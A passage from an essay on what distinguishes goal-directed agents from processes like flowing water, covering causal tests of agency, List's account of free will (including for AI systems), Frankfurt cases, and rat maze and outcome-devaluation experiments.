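| Traveller | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong stream | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak stream | 5 | 3 | 3.25 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

All three arrive, so arrival does not distinguish the traveller from the streams. The weak stream arrives late, but the strong stream's figures match the traveller's every hour, including the rise from 3 to 4. An observer with only these figures could not tell which row was the traveller's.

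The water's surface and the traveller both rise from 3 to 4, but in different ways. The water that fills the hollow came from height 5 and now lies between 3 and 4, so on average it has dropped 1.5 units. Its surface rose only because more water kept flowing down behind it. The traveller actually climbs, accepting a loss of one unit to gain four on the way down to 0, which is three units below the bottom of the hollow. If the spring dries up after the first hour, the water stays at 3 and the traveller still climbs. James's frog also accepts a temporary loss when it swims down to get round the rim. An observer can therefore tell the traveller from the water by whether they accept a temporary loss for a later gain, but not by whether they arrive.

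Height is not always the right thing to measure in this test. A marble that starts at 5 and loses little speed to friction will coast through the hollow, over the rise and down to the sea. It climbs one unit on the way, using speed it gained on the descent, so its total energy from height and motion never rises. The traveller's total does rise, because muscles supply energy that the descent did not. But an extra source of energy doesn't show that something climbed because of what lay on the other side, since wind also supplies energy to the seeds it carries over a pass. To check that, the observer would have to change where the path leads.

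Physical systems that solve mazes, like the water in Gecow's labyrinth, are a harder case. Water pumped through a flooded maze settles into a steady current that bypasses the dead ends and runs to the exit, even if the right path first leads away from it. On that stretch, the current seems to accept a loss for a later gain, just as the frog does, if we measure progress by distance to the exit. But the pressure falls all along the route, so by that measure there is no loss.

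The traveller's temporary loss also disappears if we change what we measure. Their height goes 5, 3, 4, 1, 0, which includes a loss, but the number of moves left goes 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, which doesn't. For any journey that reaches its end, some quantity falls at every step, so "temporary loss" means little until the observer has fixed what to measure. The fair choice is a quantity that has been shown to drive the system in other settings. Pressure drives the water in every pipe and channel, whereas "moves left to the sea" is useful only to someone who already assumes that the traveller is going there.

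The test can also miss real goals, so not accepting a loss is poor evidence against a goal, even though accepting one is evidence for it. A traveller who wants to reach the sea but thinks only about the next step may walk downhill and get stuck in the hollow, as the water does. On a path with heights 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0, nobody has to climb, so the test can't show whether a traveller has a goal. Climbing doesn't prove foresight either, since a traveller may cross the rise without a plan by following signposts.

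### Goals that nobody reaches

The traveller who sits in the hollow illustrates a general problem with behavioural accounts. Plasticity and persistence both concern reaching the goal, but some goal-directed behaviour never reaches it. A missile that follows a decoy was still aimed at the ship. Sometimes the goal doesn't exist, as when chemists search for an element that isn't there. Plasticity requires several routes to the goal, and in this case there are none. An account based on negative feedback has the same problem if the signal has to come from the target, because a missing element sends no signal.

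The philosopher Israel Scheffler gives the example of a dog that is shut in a cave and paws at the door. Even if the door never opens, the dog was trying to get out, and an obvious explanation of what makes this true is that it would have left if the door had opened. Tugby reports an objection from Nissen and illustrates it with a deep freeze outside the cave. When the door opens, the dog feels the cold on its nose and decides to stay, although it had been trying to get out.

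The answer becomes circular if it is amended to say that the dog would have left if the door had opened and its goal had not changed, because it then uses the word "goal" to explain what a goal is. Saying that the dog would have left in ideal conditions is also circular, because ideal conditions are those in which nothing changes its goal or gets in its way. Tugby then asks what makes the statement about the open door true. If it is true because the dog wants to get out, the behavioural account assumes the goal it was meant to explain.

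A second remedy is to look for a representation of the goal inside the system. On this view, which Adams defended in 1979, a thermostat's dial setting determines its goal even if the room never warms up. Critics usually object that the dial represents a temperature only to the people who read it. The proposal is more convincing for a traveller, who may remember the sea or have seen it on a map, but it means that goals can't be identified from outward behaviour alone.

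Tugby prefers a third remedy. He holds that things have real powers, which point towards an outcome whether or not it ever happens. A lump of salt that stays dry for ever is still soluble, and a missile in its bay still has the power to seek a target. To explain how a power can point towards something that never occurs, he argues that kinds of outcome exist as abstract entities even if they never have an instance. Many readers will find that hard to accept. The theory also relies heavily on the older tests, because Tugby thinks that every power, even an electron's, points towards some end, but that only the plastic and persistent powers of complex systems amount to having goals. He still has to say how much plasticity and persistence is enough to separate the traveller's powers from the water's.

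### Fields and the water cycle

Another response is to accept that the marble has a goal, as the biologist Daniel McShea does. His reason comes from asking how anything recovers from a mistake. Duke University's *Teleology* sets out his field theory, in which a goal-directed system consists of a small entity inside a larger field that directs it. A homing torpedo, for example, moves inside the field of sound around a ship. The sound is present wherever the torpedo drifts and can turn it back. Nothing in the future has to pull the torpedo, because the field is spread out in space and acts on it now. The entity also needs some freedom to stray, since otherwise there would be nothing to correct.

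Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, offer the dung beetle as evidence that whatever gets round obstacles is guided from outside. After collecting a ball of dung, a beetle hurries away from the pile in a straight line, over stones and through grass, before other beetles can steal the ball. It steers by polarised light from the sky. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. The experiment shows that the beetle's guidance comes from outside it. To support the claim that all such guidance is external, Babcock and McShea rely mainly on the engineering argument that a route stored entirely inside an animal would fail at the first stumble.

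Field theory describes the stream well. The water is the entity, gravity is the field, and in the hollow gravity pulls the water back from both sides. The traveller's climb is harder to explain, because gravity pulls the wrong way and there need not be an outside field that points over the rise. McShea proposes that a want is itself a kind of field, a large brain state that surrounds and directs smaller ones. In his example, someone driving to the post office finds the road closed and takes a detour, and the want is present all the way. He says this is speculation. For now, "field" covers both a force that physicists can calculate at any point and a mental state whose extent nobody has measured, and it is not clear that the two work alike.

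Babcock and McShea call a falling rock minimally goal-directed, but they don't conclude that it is an agent. They say agency requires the directing field to lie inside the system, along with the part it directs. They compare two swimmers who both move away from a beach. A rip current carries one of them out, while the other leaves to get away from noisy children. Only the second swimmer's wants control the movement. By this standard, the river has a very modest kind of goal and little or no agency.

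More strangely, Babcock and McShea also attribute some agency to a hurricane, because its rotating winds direct the eye within it. By the same reasoning, a river might have a little agency if its main current holds an eddy in place. A bacterium has more agency when it wanders aimlessly than when it follows a trail of food, because the trail controls part of what it does. Babcock and McShea welcome this result, but it implies that a lost traveller may be more of an agent than one following the coast road to the harbour. That fits badly with the ordinary idea that agents act in pursuit of goals.

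Tugby suggests that the water cycle "might well be" a goal-directed system, and the Thomistic Institute lists it among the natural processes that have an end of their own. Unlike a river, the cycle has no last stage, so its goal would presumably be a state that it keeps returning to, such as a steady circulation between sea, air and land. Tugby also holds that a part of a system has a function when it contributes to the system's goal. If the cycle has a goal, then a river may have the function of carrying water back to the sea, even if the river has no goal itself.

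The best argument for such a wide class is that narrower ones have been hard to defend. Bedau's five readings each either include pendulums or exclude kidneys, and excluding all non-living things would assume the answer. A wide class can still allow for differences of degree. Babcock suggests that how goal-directed something is depends on how far it can stray from its course and still return. A falling rock has almost no goal-directedness, a ball in a bowl has slightly more, a bacterium has more still, and a person has a great deal.

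Nagel complained that a concept that covers nearly everything is useless. Tugby has a partial reply, since the concept still excludes some things. A marble rolling across a floor, for example, doesn't return to its old line after a push to one side. Bedau's point about faults is harder to answer. A broken thermostat might keep a room at 30 degrees however the dial is set. It is plastic and persistent with respect to 30 degrees, so by those tests 30 degrees is its goal and it isn't broken.

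The scale of degrees has its own problem. If it counts how many disturbances a system can survive, it ranks the water cycle far above a traveller, since the cycle has survived ice ages and the movement of continents, while a traveller may turn back at a flooded bridge. Samengo's loss of entropy favoured the river in much the same way. Babcock could reply that the kind of recovery matters as well as the amount. But then the scale needs a way to compare kinds, and someone who accepts the wide class still has to explain why the traveller, unlike the water, leaves the hollow when the spring dries up.

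## What does it mean to say that a system could have done otherwise?

One explanation is that the traveller could have stayed in the hollow and chose to leave, whereas the water could only stay. But "could have done otherwise" can mean either that the system would have behaved differently if conditions had been different (the conditional sense), or that more than one course was open to it in the conditions that actually held (the outright sense).

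Almost everything could have done otherwise in the conditional sense. The water, for example, would have left the hollow if the spring had kept running. So this sense helps to distinguish the traveller from the water only if some differences in behaviour count as signs of a goal and others don't.

### Changing what an action leads to

In *Discovering Agents*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues count only the differences in behaviour that depend on what an action leads to. They base their definition of an agent on this test, which the water in the landslide example failed. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably set a different price if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as any plug could, but it is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were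 wider.

They make the idea precise with a causal graph, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. *D* is the direction in which the mouse sets off, *X* is the square it lands on, and *U* is whether it gets some cheese, so the arrows run *D* → *X* → *U*. The ground is icy. The mouse lands on the side it aims for with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. The mouse's chances of getting it are:

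- aiming right: *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70
- aiming left: (1 − *p*)*q* + *p*(1 − *q*) = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30

So far the graph contains the mouse's move but not its policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a second node for each variable, called a mechanism variable, which represents the rule by which that variable depends on its causes. *X̃* is the slipperiness of the ice, *Ũ* is the rule for where the cheese is, and *D̃* is the mouse's policy. A "mechanism" in this sense is just a rule, and it may belong to a system that has a goal.

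If somebody moves the cheese so that *q* falls to 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that knows this will aim left. It will also aim left if *q* stays at 0.9 and the ice changes so that *p* falls to 0.25. The graph therefore needs arrows from *Ũ* and *X̃* to *D̃*. Both run from a rule about a later event to a rule about an earlier one. No influence travels back in time, because the mouse learns the new odds before it moves.

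An experimenter finds these arrows by holding everything else fixed, changing one variable, and seeing whether another responds. Two further checks show why a policy responds:

1. Cut the action off from its effects. If the mouse lands in the same place whichever way it sets off, it has no reason to respond to where the cheese is. If it still responds, it is not doing so for the sake of the effects.
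2. Cut a possible goal off from its own effects. If landing on the right no longer makes cheese more likely, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. The cheese has no further effects in this graph, so the mouse's response to it survives the check.

A variable counts as a decision if its rule responds to the rule for some other variable and that response passes both checks. The other variable then counts as a goal. In a simple causal chain, where *X* affects *Y* and *Y* affects *Z*, no rule responds to any other, so the procedure finds no agents.

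### A fork with exchanged ends

Suppose the valley divides. The left branch is steep and leads to the sea, and the right branch is gentle and leads to a salt pan. Water goes left, and so do travellers bound for the sea. Engineers then cross the two routes far downstream, carrying one over the other, so that the left branch now leads to the salt pan and the right branch to the sea. The slopes at the fork do not change.

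The water still goes left. A traveller who knows about the engineers' work goes right. A traveller with an old map goes left and ends up at the salt pan with the water. For comparison, the last row of the table shows what happens if the engineers leave the far ends alone and exchange the slopes at the fork instead:

| Arrangement | Water | Informed traveller | Traveller with the old map |
|---|---|---|---|
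| Original | Left, to the sea | Left, to the sea | Left, to the sea |
| Far ends exchanged | Left, to the salt pan | Right, to the sea | Left, to the salt pan |
| Slopes exchanged | Right, to the salt pan | Left, to the sea | Left, to the sea |

The water always takes the steeper branch, so its course changes only when the slopes change. In the causal graph, *D* is the branch taken and *X* is the place where that branch ends. Exchanging the far ends of the branches changes *X̃*, and the informed traveller's policy responds to this change but the water's does not.

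Exchanging the slopes also separates the water from the traveller with the old map, who ignores the slopes. Ignoring them isn't enough to show that this traveller is going to the sea, because somebody who always keeps left would ignore them too. The informed traveller's switch is better evidence. To rule out other reasons for it, such as the noise of the digging, the engineers could apply the first of the two checks and join both branches to a single road just past the fork. An informed traveller would then have no reason to prefer either branch.

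The exchange tests for one suspected goal at a time. Someone who only wants exercise may take the steep branch whatever lies at the end, and someone collecting salt will switch in the opposite direction. Psychologists use a related procedure with animals called outcome devaluation, in which the action still produces the same result, but the animal no longer wants that result.

Water can sometimes respond to the far end of a channel. If the salt pan fills up, the water may back up to the fork and spill into the other branch. Over thousands of years, a big drop at the far end of a branch can erode upstream until it changes the slopes at the fork. In both cases, the far end matters only because it changes the water level or the slope at the fork. If an experimenter holds these fixed, the response disappears.

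But the informed traveller's response also disappears if the experimenter holds the traveller's beliefs fixed, so this can't be the whole difference. A better way to distinguish the traveller from the water is to vary how the change reaches the fork. A map, a signpost or a shepherd's warning can each send the traveller towards the sea. If somebody uses a gate to raise the water level in the left branch, the water goes right, whether the right branch leads to the sea or the salt pan.

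### What the traveller has to know

The traveller with the old map wants to reach the sea as much as the informed one does, but still takes the same branch as the water when the far ends change. The causal test therefore works only on systems that know about the change or can learn about it. For a mouse that plays the game many times, Kenton and colleagues require a change to the ice or the cheese to last through all the rounds, so that the mouse can adapt. A change in a single round, made after the mouse has finished learning, takes it by surprise and doesn't show what its policy would have been if it had been able to adapt.

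People are easy to test in this way because an experimenter can tell them what has changed. A river can't be told, so someone who believed it had a goal might argue that it is in the same position as the traveller with the old map. The best reply is to compare how the two behave over time. Water runs through the fork every day for years without shifting towards the branch that leads to the sea, while a traveller who has ended up at the salt pan once will probably take the other branch next time.

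The requirement that an agent adapt also excludes some devices that people describe in terms of goals. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so by the causal definition the thermostat is not an agent. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as one, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known how the heater would work. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to programs that are trained by reward and then frozen. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished program, because it no longer adapts.

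They admit that this is inconvenient but think it reveals something about simple agents, which often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Similarly, when a traveller follows written directions without knowing where they lead, the traveller's steps lead to the sea because of the writer's policy. The written instruction is "left at the fork" whatever the engineers do, but the writer would have put "right" if they had known about the exchange.

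Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions. Agents must always choose the best policy available, and they must not switch between equally good policies for no reason. Many people who want to reach the sea would violate both conditions. The proof also assumes that only decisions have rules that respond to other rules in a way that passes both checks. Without these assumptions, the procedure may identify decisions where there are none. Someone testing whether a river is an agent can't simply assume that natural processes never respond in this way. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter puts in the graph, so the test doesn't remove the observer's influence.

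Even so, the causal test avoids the problem with Gecow's "no choice", because it doesn't depend on whether the outcome was fixed from the start. It compares what would happen under different arrangements, and those outcomes can differ even if the laws are deterministic.

### Two courses open at the same level

For the same reason, the causal test does not show whether a system could have done otherwise in the outright sense. An informed traveller passes the test even if the laws of physics allowed only one branch that day.

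In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, the philosopher Christian List (2011) argues that free will requires more than a conditional. On one traditional view, people could have done otherwise if they would have succeeded had they tried. List objects that someone with a deep obsession may only ever be able to try one thing, even if they would succeed at something else if they tried it. (The view also doesn't help identify agents, because only an agent can try.) A second view appeals to general dispositions. List objects that a pianist who normally plays a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes at an audition has the disposition but can't play the piece there and then.

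The obvious obstacle to a stronger view is determinism. List calls the world deterministic if any two physically possible complete histories that agree up to some moment also agree forever after. In a deterministic world, only one physical future is possible at any moment. List accepts this implication, but he denies that only one action is then possible for the agent. Physics describes the world in full detail, while a theory of human action describes people and their surroundings more coarsely, in terms such as beliefs, wants and options.

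Suppose that *a* and *b* are two complete physical states of the traveller and the surroundings at the fork. They differ only in some microscopic detail of the traveller's brain. Both realise the same agent-level state *F*, in which a rested traveller who knows both branches is deciding between them. If σ is the coarse-graining that takes each physical state to its agent-level state, then:

- σ(*a*) = σ(*b*) = *F*
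- *a* leads, by deterministic laws, to a state in which the traveller goes left
- *b* leads, by the same laws, to a state in which the traveller goes right

Each physical state has only one future, but *F* has two. For List, an action is possible for the agent if it continues the agent-level history up to that moment. So *a* and *b* must also have the same agent-level past, even though their physical pasts differ all the way back. If they share that past, both branches are open to the traveller at the agent level.

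He gives two reasons for using the agent's level to decide what an agent can do. One is how people ordinarily use the word "can". Drawing on the linguist Angelika Kratzer, he holds that "can" always means "can, in view of certain facts", though people often leave those facts unsaid. Someone in London can get to Paris by plane, train or overnight bus in view of the available transport, but perhaps only by bus in view of their bank balance. When people say that Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, they mean in view of his capacities as an agent, not in view of every physical event that led up to the murder.

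The other reason comes from scientific theories of decision, which model people as having a set of options. Adding or removing an option can change what a theory predicts even if nobody chooses it. List argues that this makes little sense unless people could in some way have chosen it. Since he also thinks that our best theories in a field are the best guide to what exists there, he takes these options to be real. This argument will not persuade someone who regards options as merely a useful device for prediction.

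List argues that even if both branches are open, it need not be a fluke that the traveller takes the one that leads to the sea, because what is possible for an agent differs from what is rational for them. The traveller could have gone right, but only going left fitted what they wanted and believed. He accepts that if psychologists found that a person's agent-level history allowed only one action, that person could not have done otherwise, whatever physicists found.

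### The river's open courses

By the same reasoning, a river can also have more than one possible course. Suppose a river reaches two channels of almost equal depth, and a hydrologist records only the rainfall and the depth of the water. Two floods may have identical records until they reach the channels. But in one, a few floating branches are in a slightly different position, so they jam in the left channel and push most of the water to the right. Each flood follows deterministic laws, but at the level of the hydrologist's record, the river had two possible futures.

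List accepts that the point is general. In List (2024), *Can AI systems have free will?*, he says that it holds for any system that people can describe at more than one level. A process may be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another, whether it involves a brain, a computer or a flood. Open courses are therefore not enough for free will, and List sets out three conditions:

- The system is an intentional agent, which acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
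- It sometimes has alternative courses of action to choose from.
- Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

The river may satisfy the second condition in a thin sense, but it doesn't satisfy the first, intentional agency. List's test for intentional agency is whether treating a system as an agent explains its behaviour better than not doing so. It doesn't for the river, as the landslide example showed. But List thinks it is practically impossible to explain why people vote, keep promises or turn up for work without mentioning beliefs and desires.

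The third condition uses the conditional sense again. A desire makes the difference to an action only if the person would not have acted that way without it, and would still have acted that way with it in similar circumstances. A traveller's wish to reach the sea makes the difference at the fork if they would not have gone left without it, and would still have gone left with it had the day been a little colder or the path a little muddier. The hydrologist's river has no desires, so it does not meet this condition.

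So having more than one possible course can't be what distinguishes the traveller from the river. On List's account, an observer first has to show that the traveller is an intentional agent. Describing the traveller that way then implies alternatives, because explaining someone's behaviour by their goals already treats them as choosing between options.

### Objections to possibility at a higher level

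Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, argues that determinism closes off the alternatives after all. He builds a small model with three physical states, each of which leads to exactly one state at the next moment, so that there are three physical histories. He gives them starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. At the first two moments, the second and third histories look the same at the agent level. At the third moment, they separate. An agent in the shared state therefore seems to have two possible futures, with these probabilities:

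- following the second history: 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375
- following the third history: 0.5 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.625

So far, the model seems to support List, but Gebharter objects to its starting probabilities. List wants to show that people really have alternatives, whereas uncertainty about the starting state could help explain why someone might feel free, since people don't know the exact physical state of their own brains. If the world started in the second state, that state should have a probability of 1. The agent then follows the second history with a probability of 1, so only one future is possible.

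The calculation is correct, but it refutes List only if the physical starting state is among the facts to hold fixed, which he denies. He also compares higher-level probabilities to those in statistical mechanics, where physicists assign probabilities to the behaviour of a gas although the underlying laws may be deterministic. Gebharter could reply that those probabilities, too, only reflect what physicists don't know. The disagreement is then about whether the possibilities in a coarse description are real or only reflect gaps in somebody's knowledge.

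Elzein and Pernu (2017), in *Supervenient freedom and the free will deadlock*, discuss the same kind of view under the name "supervenient libertarianism". The view is attractive because it seems to satisfy both sides. On this view, people must be able to do otherwise in their actual circumstances, with the past and the laws held constant, as those who think determinism rules out free will maintain, but they can do so in a deterministic world. Elzein and Pernu conclude that the view has serious problems and does not break the deadlock. Peck, in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism*, argues that the possibilities List describes remain hypothetical, despite List's efforts to avoid the older conditional accounts. This seems a fair worry about the fork, because the traveller in state *a* would have gone right if the physical state had been *b*, but it was *a*.

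Some researchers instead deny that everything is settled at the lowest level. *Naturalising Agent Causation* (Potter and Mitchell, 2022) lists eight criteria that a system must meet, to some degree, to be a cause of its own actions. One is indeterminacy at the low level. Water is made of the same kinds of particles as people, so indeterminacy alone is no more likely than List's open courses to distinguish the traveller from the river. But Potter and Mitchell also require, for example, that the system starts some of its activity from within and has norms of its own.

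The dispute over List's account matters a great deal for free will and responsibility, but it does little to help an observer at the fork distinguish the traveller from the water. If the world is deterministic and we hold its full physical state fixed, neither could have done otherwise, whereas both could have if we hold only a coarse description fixed.

### From people to AI systems

List also applies his three conditions to AI systems. At a low level, an AI system carries out vast numbers of logic-gate operations, which may be entirely deterministic. At a higher level, people may explain what the system does in terms of its representations and goals. He argues that if the higher-level explanation is clearly better, the system has alternatives at that level and may have free will in a practical sense. The system need not be conscious or unpredictable. For example, List's friends can predict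 that he will order a drink without alcohol, but the choice is still his.

Some simple machines seem to count as agents too easily. A chess computer compares the legal moves and picks the one with the highest score, which sounds like a choice. List replies that one can also describe the computer as a fixed rule that takes each position to the next, and he sees no need to call it a choosing agent when this description works just as well. He says the same about thermostats. His reply may not hold for chess, since Dennett argued that tracing the program is a hopeless way to predict a good chess computer's next move. List also notes that the fixed rule may not avoid talk of goals if people can state it only by referring to the scores.

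The causal definition and List's account agree about the thermostat but may disagree about more capable machines. A program that no longer learns generally fails the causal test, even if people can't explain its behaviour without mentioning goals. On List's account, the need to mention goals would be evidence that the program is an agent. The disagreement shrinks if a program can respond to information about a change without further training. For example, a route planner that is told the ends have been exchanged and then sends its user to the right has adapted its directions much as the informed traveller did.

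List is cautious about whether current language models have beliefs. They may give inconsistent answers to different users, which is a reason to doubt that they have stable beliefs. But he also cites work that found representations of space and time inside such models. He treats the question as largely empirical, which fits his general view that we need separate evidence of agency, whatever alternatives a system has.

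### Does an agent need alternatives at all?

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people can be morally responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. His cases involve somebody who would intervene if necessary but never has to. In a version set at the fork, a hidden observer wants the traveller to go left and can control the traveller's decision. If the traveller shows any sign of deciding to go right, the observer will make them decide to go left. But the traveller wants to reach the sea and goes left without interference.

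The traveller could not have gone right, but going left still seems to be something the traveller did, since the observer played no part in it. Frankfurt was writing about responsibility, but the case is at least as convincing for agency, which usually requires less. A common reply is that the traveller still had a small alternative, because they could have begun to decide on the right-hand branch before the observer stepped in. That may be true, but it is hard to see why the possibility of briefly beginning to decide, without result, would make the walk an action.

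Frankfurt's traveller also shows why the choice of observables matters for the causal test. Suppose the engineers swap the far ends, and the traveller knows about the swap but not about the observer. The traveller starts to decide to go right, but the observer intervenes and the traveller goes left to the salt pan. Someone who records only the branch taken sees the traveller go left in both arrangements, like the water, but would see a difference if they also recorded what the traveller was about to decide. *Discovering Agents* includes a similar arrangement, in which a person can override a machine's decision, and its graph has separate variables for the decision and the action that follows.

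List keeps alternatives as a requirement for free will. He suggests making sense of Frankfurt's cases by separating the agent's own state from that of the surroundings, since an inability may come from either. The hidden observer in these cases belongs to the surroundings. List takes Martin Luther's "here I stand; I can do no other", which seems to describe an inability in the agent, to mean that Luther could not do anything else without betraying his convictions. This implies that he could have done otherwise.

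An ordinary traveller on the only road to the sea is in a less extreme position. The road has no fork, but the traveller can still stop or turn back. If the road now led to the salt pan instead, an informed traveller would turn back. To remove these alternatives as well, suppose the traveller is on a raft in a deep gorge, with no paddle and nowhere to land, and a log is floating beside them. While they are in the gorge, the traveller and the log move in the same way, and would do so wherever the gorge led.

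Even in the gorge, the traveller is heading for the sea in a sense that the log is not, because the traveller boarded the raft to get there. An informed traveller would not have boarded if the gorge had led to the salt pan, but the log would have floated into the gorge anyway. So an agent doesn't need alternatives at every moment, but its policy has to give different results in at least some situations. Something that would do the same thing in every possible situation would not have a policy in any useful sense. An observer needs more than the agent does, because someone who only ever sees the traveller inside the gorge can't tell from the traveller's movements whether anyone on the raft is trying to get anywhere.

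## What do learning and transfer add?

Even outside the gorge, an observer who sees only familiar conditions may mistake a fixed rule for a goal. Suppose somebody has walked from the mountain to the sea every week for years. A list of directions, such as "left at the fork, right at the chapel, over the bridge", accounts for each walk as well as "wants to reach the sea" does. The list can even handle an obstacle if it includes an instruction for it, such as "if the bridge is closed, use the ford".

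The list fails when something happens that it doesn't cover. If a flood destroys the bridge and makes the ford too deep, a person who only follows the list stops at the bank, while a person who wants to reach the sea looks for another crossing. If the traveller finds one, that is good evidence of a goal, because a list could produce the same behaviour only if its writer had foreseen the flood. Failing to find one is weaker evidence against a goal, since the traveller may not know the valley.

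Learning matters for a similar reason. A traveller who discovers a new crossing and uses it again the next week has added a line to the list that nobody supplied. Transfer means using something learned in one setting to reach a goal in another, and it is even harder to imitate with a list.

### Turns, places and detours

Psychologists argued about fixed rules and goals for decades, mostly over rats in mazes. They agreed that rats make fewer errors and run faster with practice. Stimulus-response theorists held that the sight or smell of a junction triggers a particular turn more and more strongly. Their favourite comparison, according to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, was a telephone switchboard connecting incoming signals to outgoing ones. The psychologist Edward Tolman thought that rats also learn how the maze is laid out.

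In 1930, Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik let three groups of hungry rats explore a maze daily. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and one found none until the eleventh day. Almost immediately after that, the third group made about as few errors as the group that had always found food. These rats had apparently learned the maze without a food reward, but showed what they had learned only when there was food to reach. Psychologists call this latent learning. Leaving the maze may have been a small reward, but that doesn't easily explain such a sudden improvement.

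*Place vs. Response Learning* explains how a plus-shaped maze can separate two things a rat might have learned. Suppose a rat always starts from the south arm and finds food in the east arm. It may have learned to turn right, or to go to the place where the food is. If the experimenter starts it from the north arm instead, turning right takes it west, while reaching the food requires a left turn. The first trial from the north arm can therefore distinguish the two rules, even though they produce the same behavior in training.

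Tolman and Honzik also built a maze to test detours, and *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* recreates it with simulated rats. Three alleys of different lengths lead from the start to the food, and the two shorter ones join before they reach it. A block early in the shortest alley leaves the middle alley open, but a block beyond the junction closes both. When rats that knew all three alleys met a block beyond the junction, they tended to turn back and take the longest alley without trying the middle one. A rat that had learned only an order of preference among the alleys would have tried the middle one first. Water pumped into the maze would also come out through the longest alley, but it would fill the other two up to the block.

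The evidence for short cuts is much weaker. In 1946, Tolman and his colleagues trained 56 rats to cross a central platform and follow a winding runway to a reward. They then blocked the runway and opened other paths. The rats' most common choice was the path that pointed towards where the reward had been, and many psychologists took this as a sign that rats have a mental map. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of this and later experiments, found that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence for short-cutting. *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* tested people in a virtual version with eighteen new routes and didn't find short-cutting either. In the original experiment, the only light in the room was a desk lamp behind the reward, so a rat that ran towards the light would have chosen the same path as one with a map.

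What Tolman meant by a map is also disputed. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading Tolman's 1948 article as a break with behaviourism and a turn to inner representations distorts it. The detour result does not depend on this dispute, because a rat that skips the useless middle alley has used its knowledge of one part of the maze to reach food through another, whatever form that knowledge takes.

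### Making the food unpleasant

A detour experiment changes the route to a reward, whereas outcome devaluation changes the reward's value to the animal. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then gave the experimental group an aversion to the earned food and the control group an aversion to the free food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the earned food was sucrose pellets, and the aversion came from an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When the rats had the lever again, pressing it produced nothing, and in both of the 1981 experiments the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed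 less than the controls.

The final test gave no food. If it had, each press would have produced something unpleasant, which could have weakened a mere connection between lever and pressing during the test. Without food, a rat has to combine two facts it learned separately: the lever gives these pellets, and these pellets are now nasty. Illness in general can't explain the difference, because the controls had been ill too, and their aversion was about as strong in a later test.

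A river's flow doesn't depend on a valued outcome, so there is nothing to devalue. Polluting the sea, for example, wouldn't change the rate at which the water arrives, as long as the sea level stayed the same.

Rats don't always take account of the change at once. Balleine and colleagues trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and pressing a lever (or the reverse), for a sugar solution. Eight rats had the injection straight after the sugar session, and eight had it six hours later, which was too late to produce the aversion. In the sugar session, the two groups had performed the second action at similar rates, 6.9 and 6.5 times a minute. In the test without sugar the next day, the rats with the aversion performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often.

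In a second experiment, every rat had the injection immediately, and half then tasted the sugar again before the test. Those rats performed the first action less than the others did. So a rat may keep performing an action that is not close to the reward until it has tasted the reward again and found that it no longer likes it. Balleine and colleagues note that experiments by Rescorla found a drop in responding without a second taste, and they suggest that the difference depends on how close the action is to the reward. A rat that hasn't tasted the sugar again is in much the same position as the traveller with the old map, so its persistence is poor evidence that it has no goal.

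### Habits

Long practice can also make an animal fail the test. Heavily trained rats have sometimes kept pressing for food they had come to dislike. Psychologists call such a response a habit, meaning that the situation triggers it regardless of the result's value. In the rat experiment in *Stimulus control of habits*, devaluation sharply reduced how many pellets the rats ate, but had no detectable effect on how much they pressed when no pellets came. When pressing produced pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the others, which suggests that they could correct what had looked like a fixed rule.

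Researchers have struggled to produce this effect of practice in people. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failed attempts. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, repetition made responses feel more automatic to participants, but the responses remained just as sensitive to a change in value. The paper also notes that the effect doesn't always replicate in rats, and suggests that people may need weeks or months of repetition, more than fits into an experiment.

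The failure to detect habits may be due to the test rather than the training. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a different test, in which responding prevents the reward instead of producing it, but they didn't detect habits either. Researchers may also make the opposite mistake and take goal-directed actions for habits. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that this can happen when the experimenter doesn't make the reward unpleasant enough, because people who still want it will keep responding.

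So passing a devaluation test is much better evidence for a goal than failing one is against it. Even a true habit doesn't put an animal in the same class as the river. Someone who drives towards the office on a day off follows a fixed rule for a few minutes, but will turn round when they notice their mistake.

### Three classes of information processing

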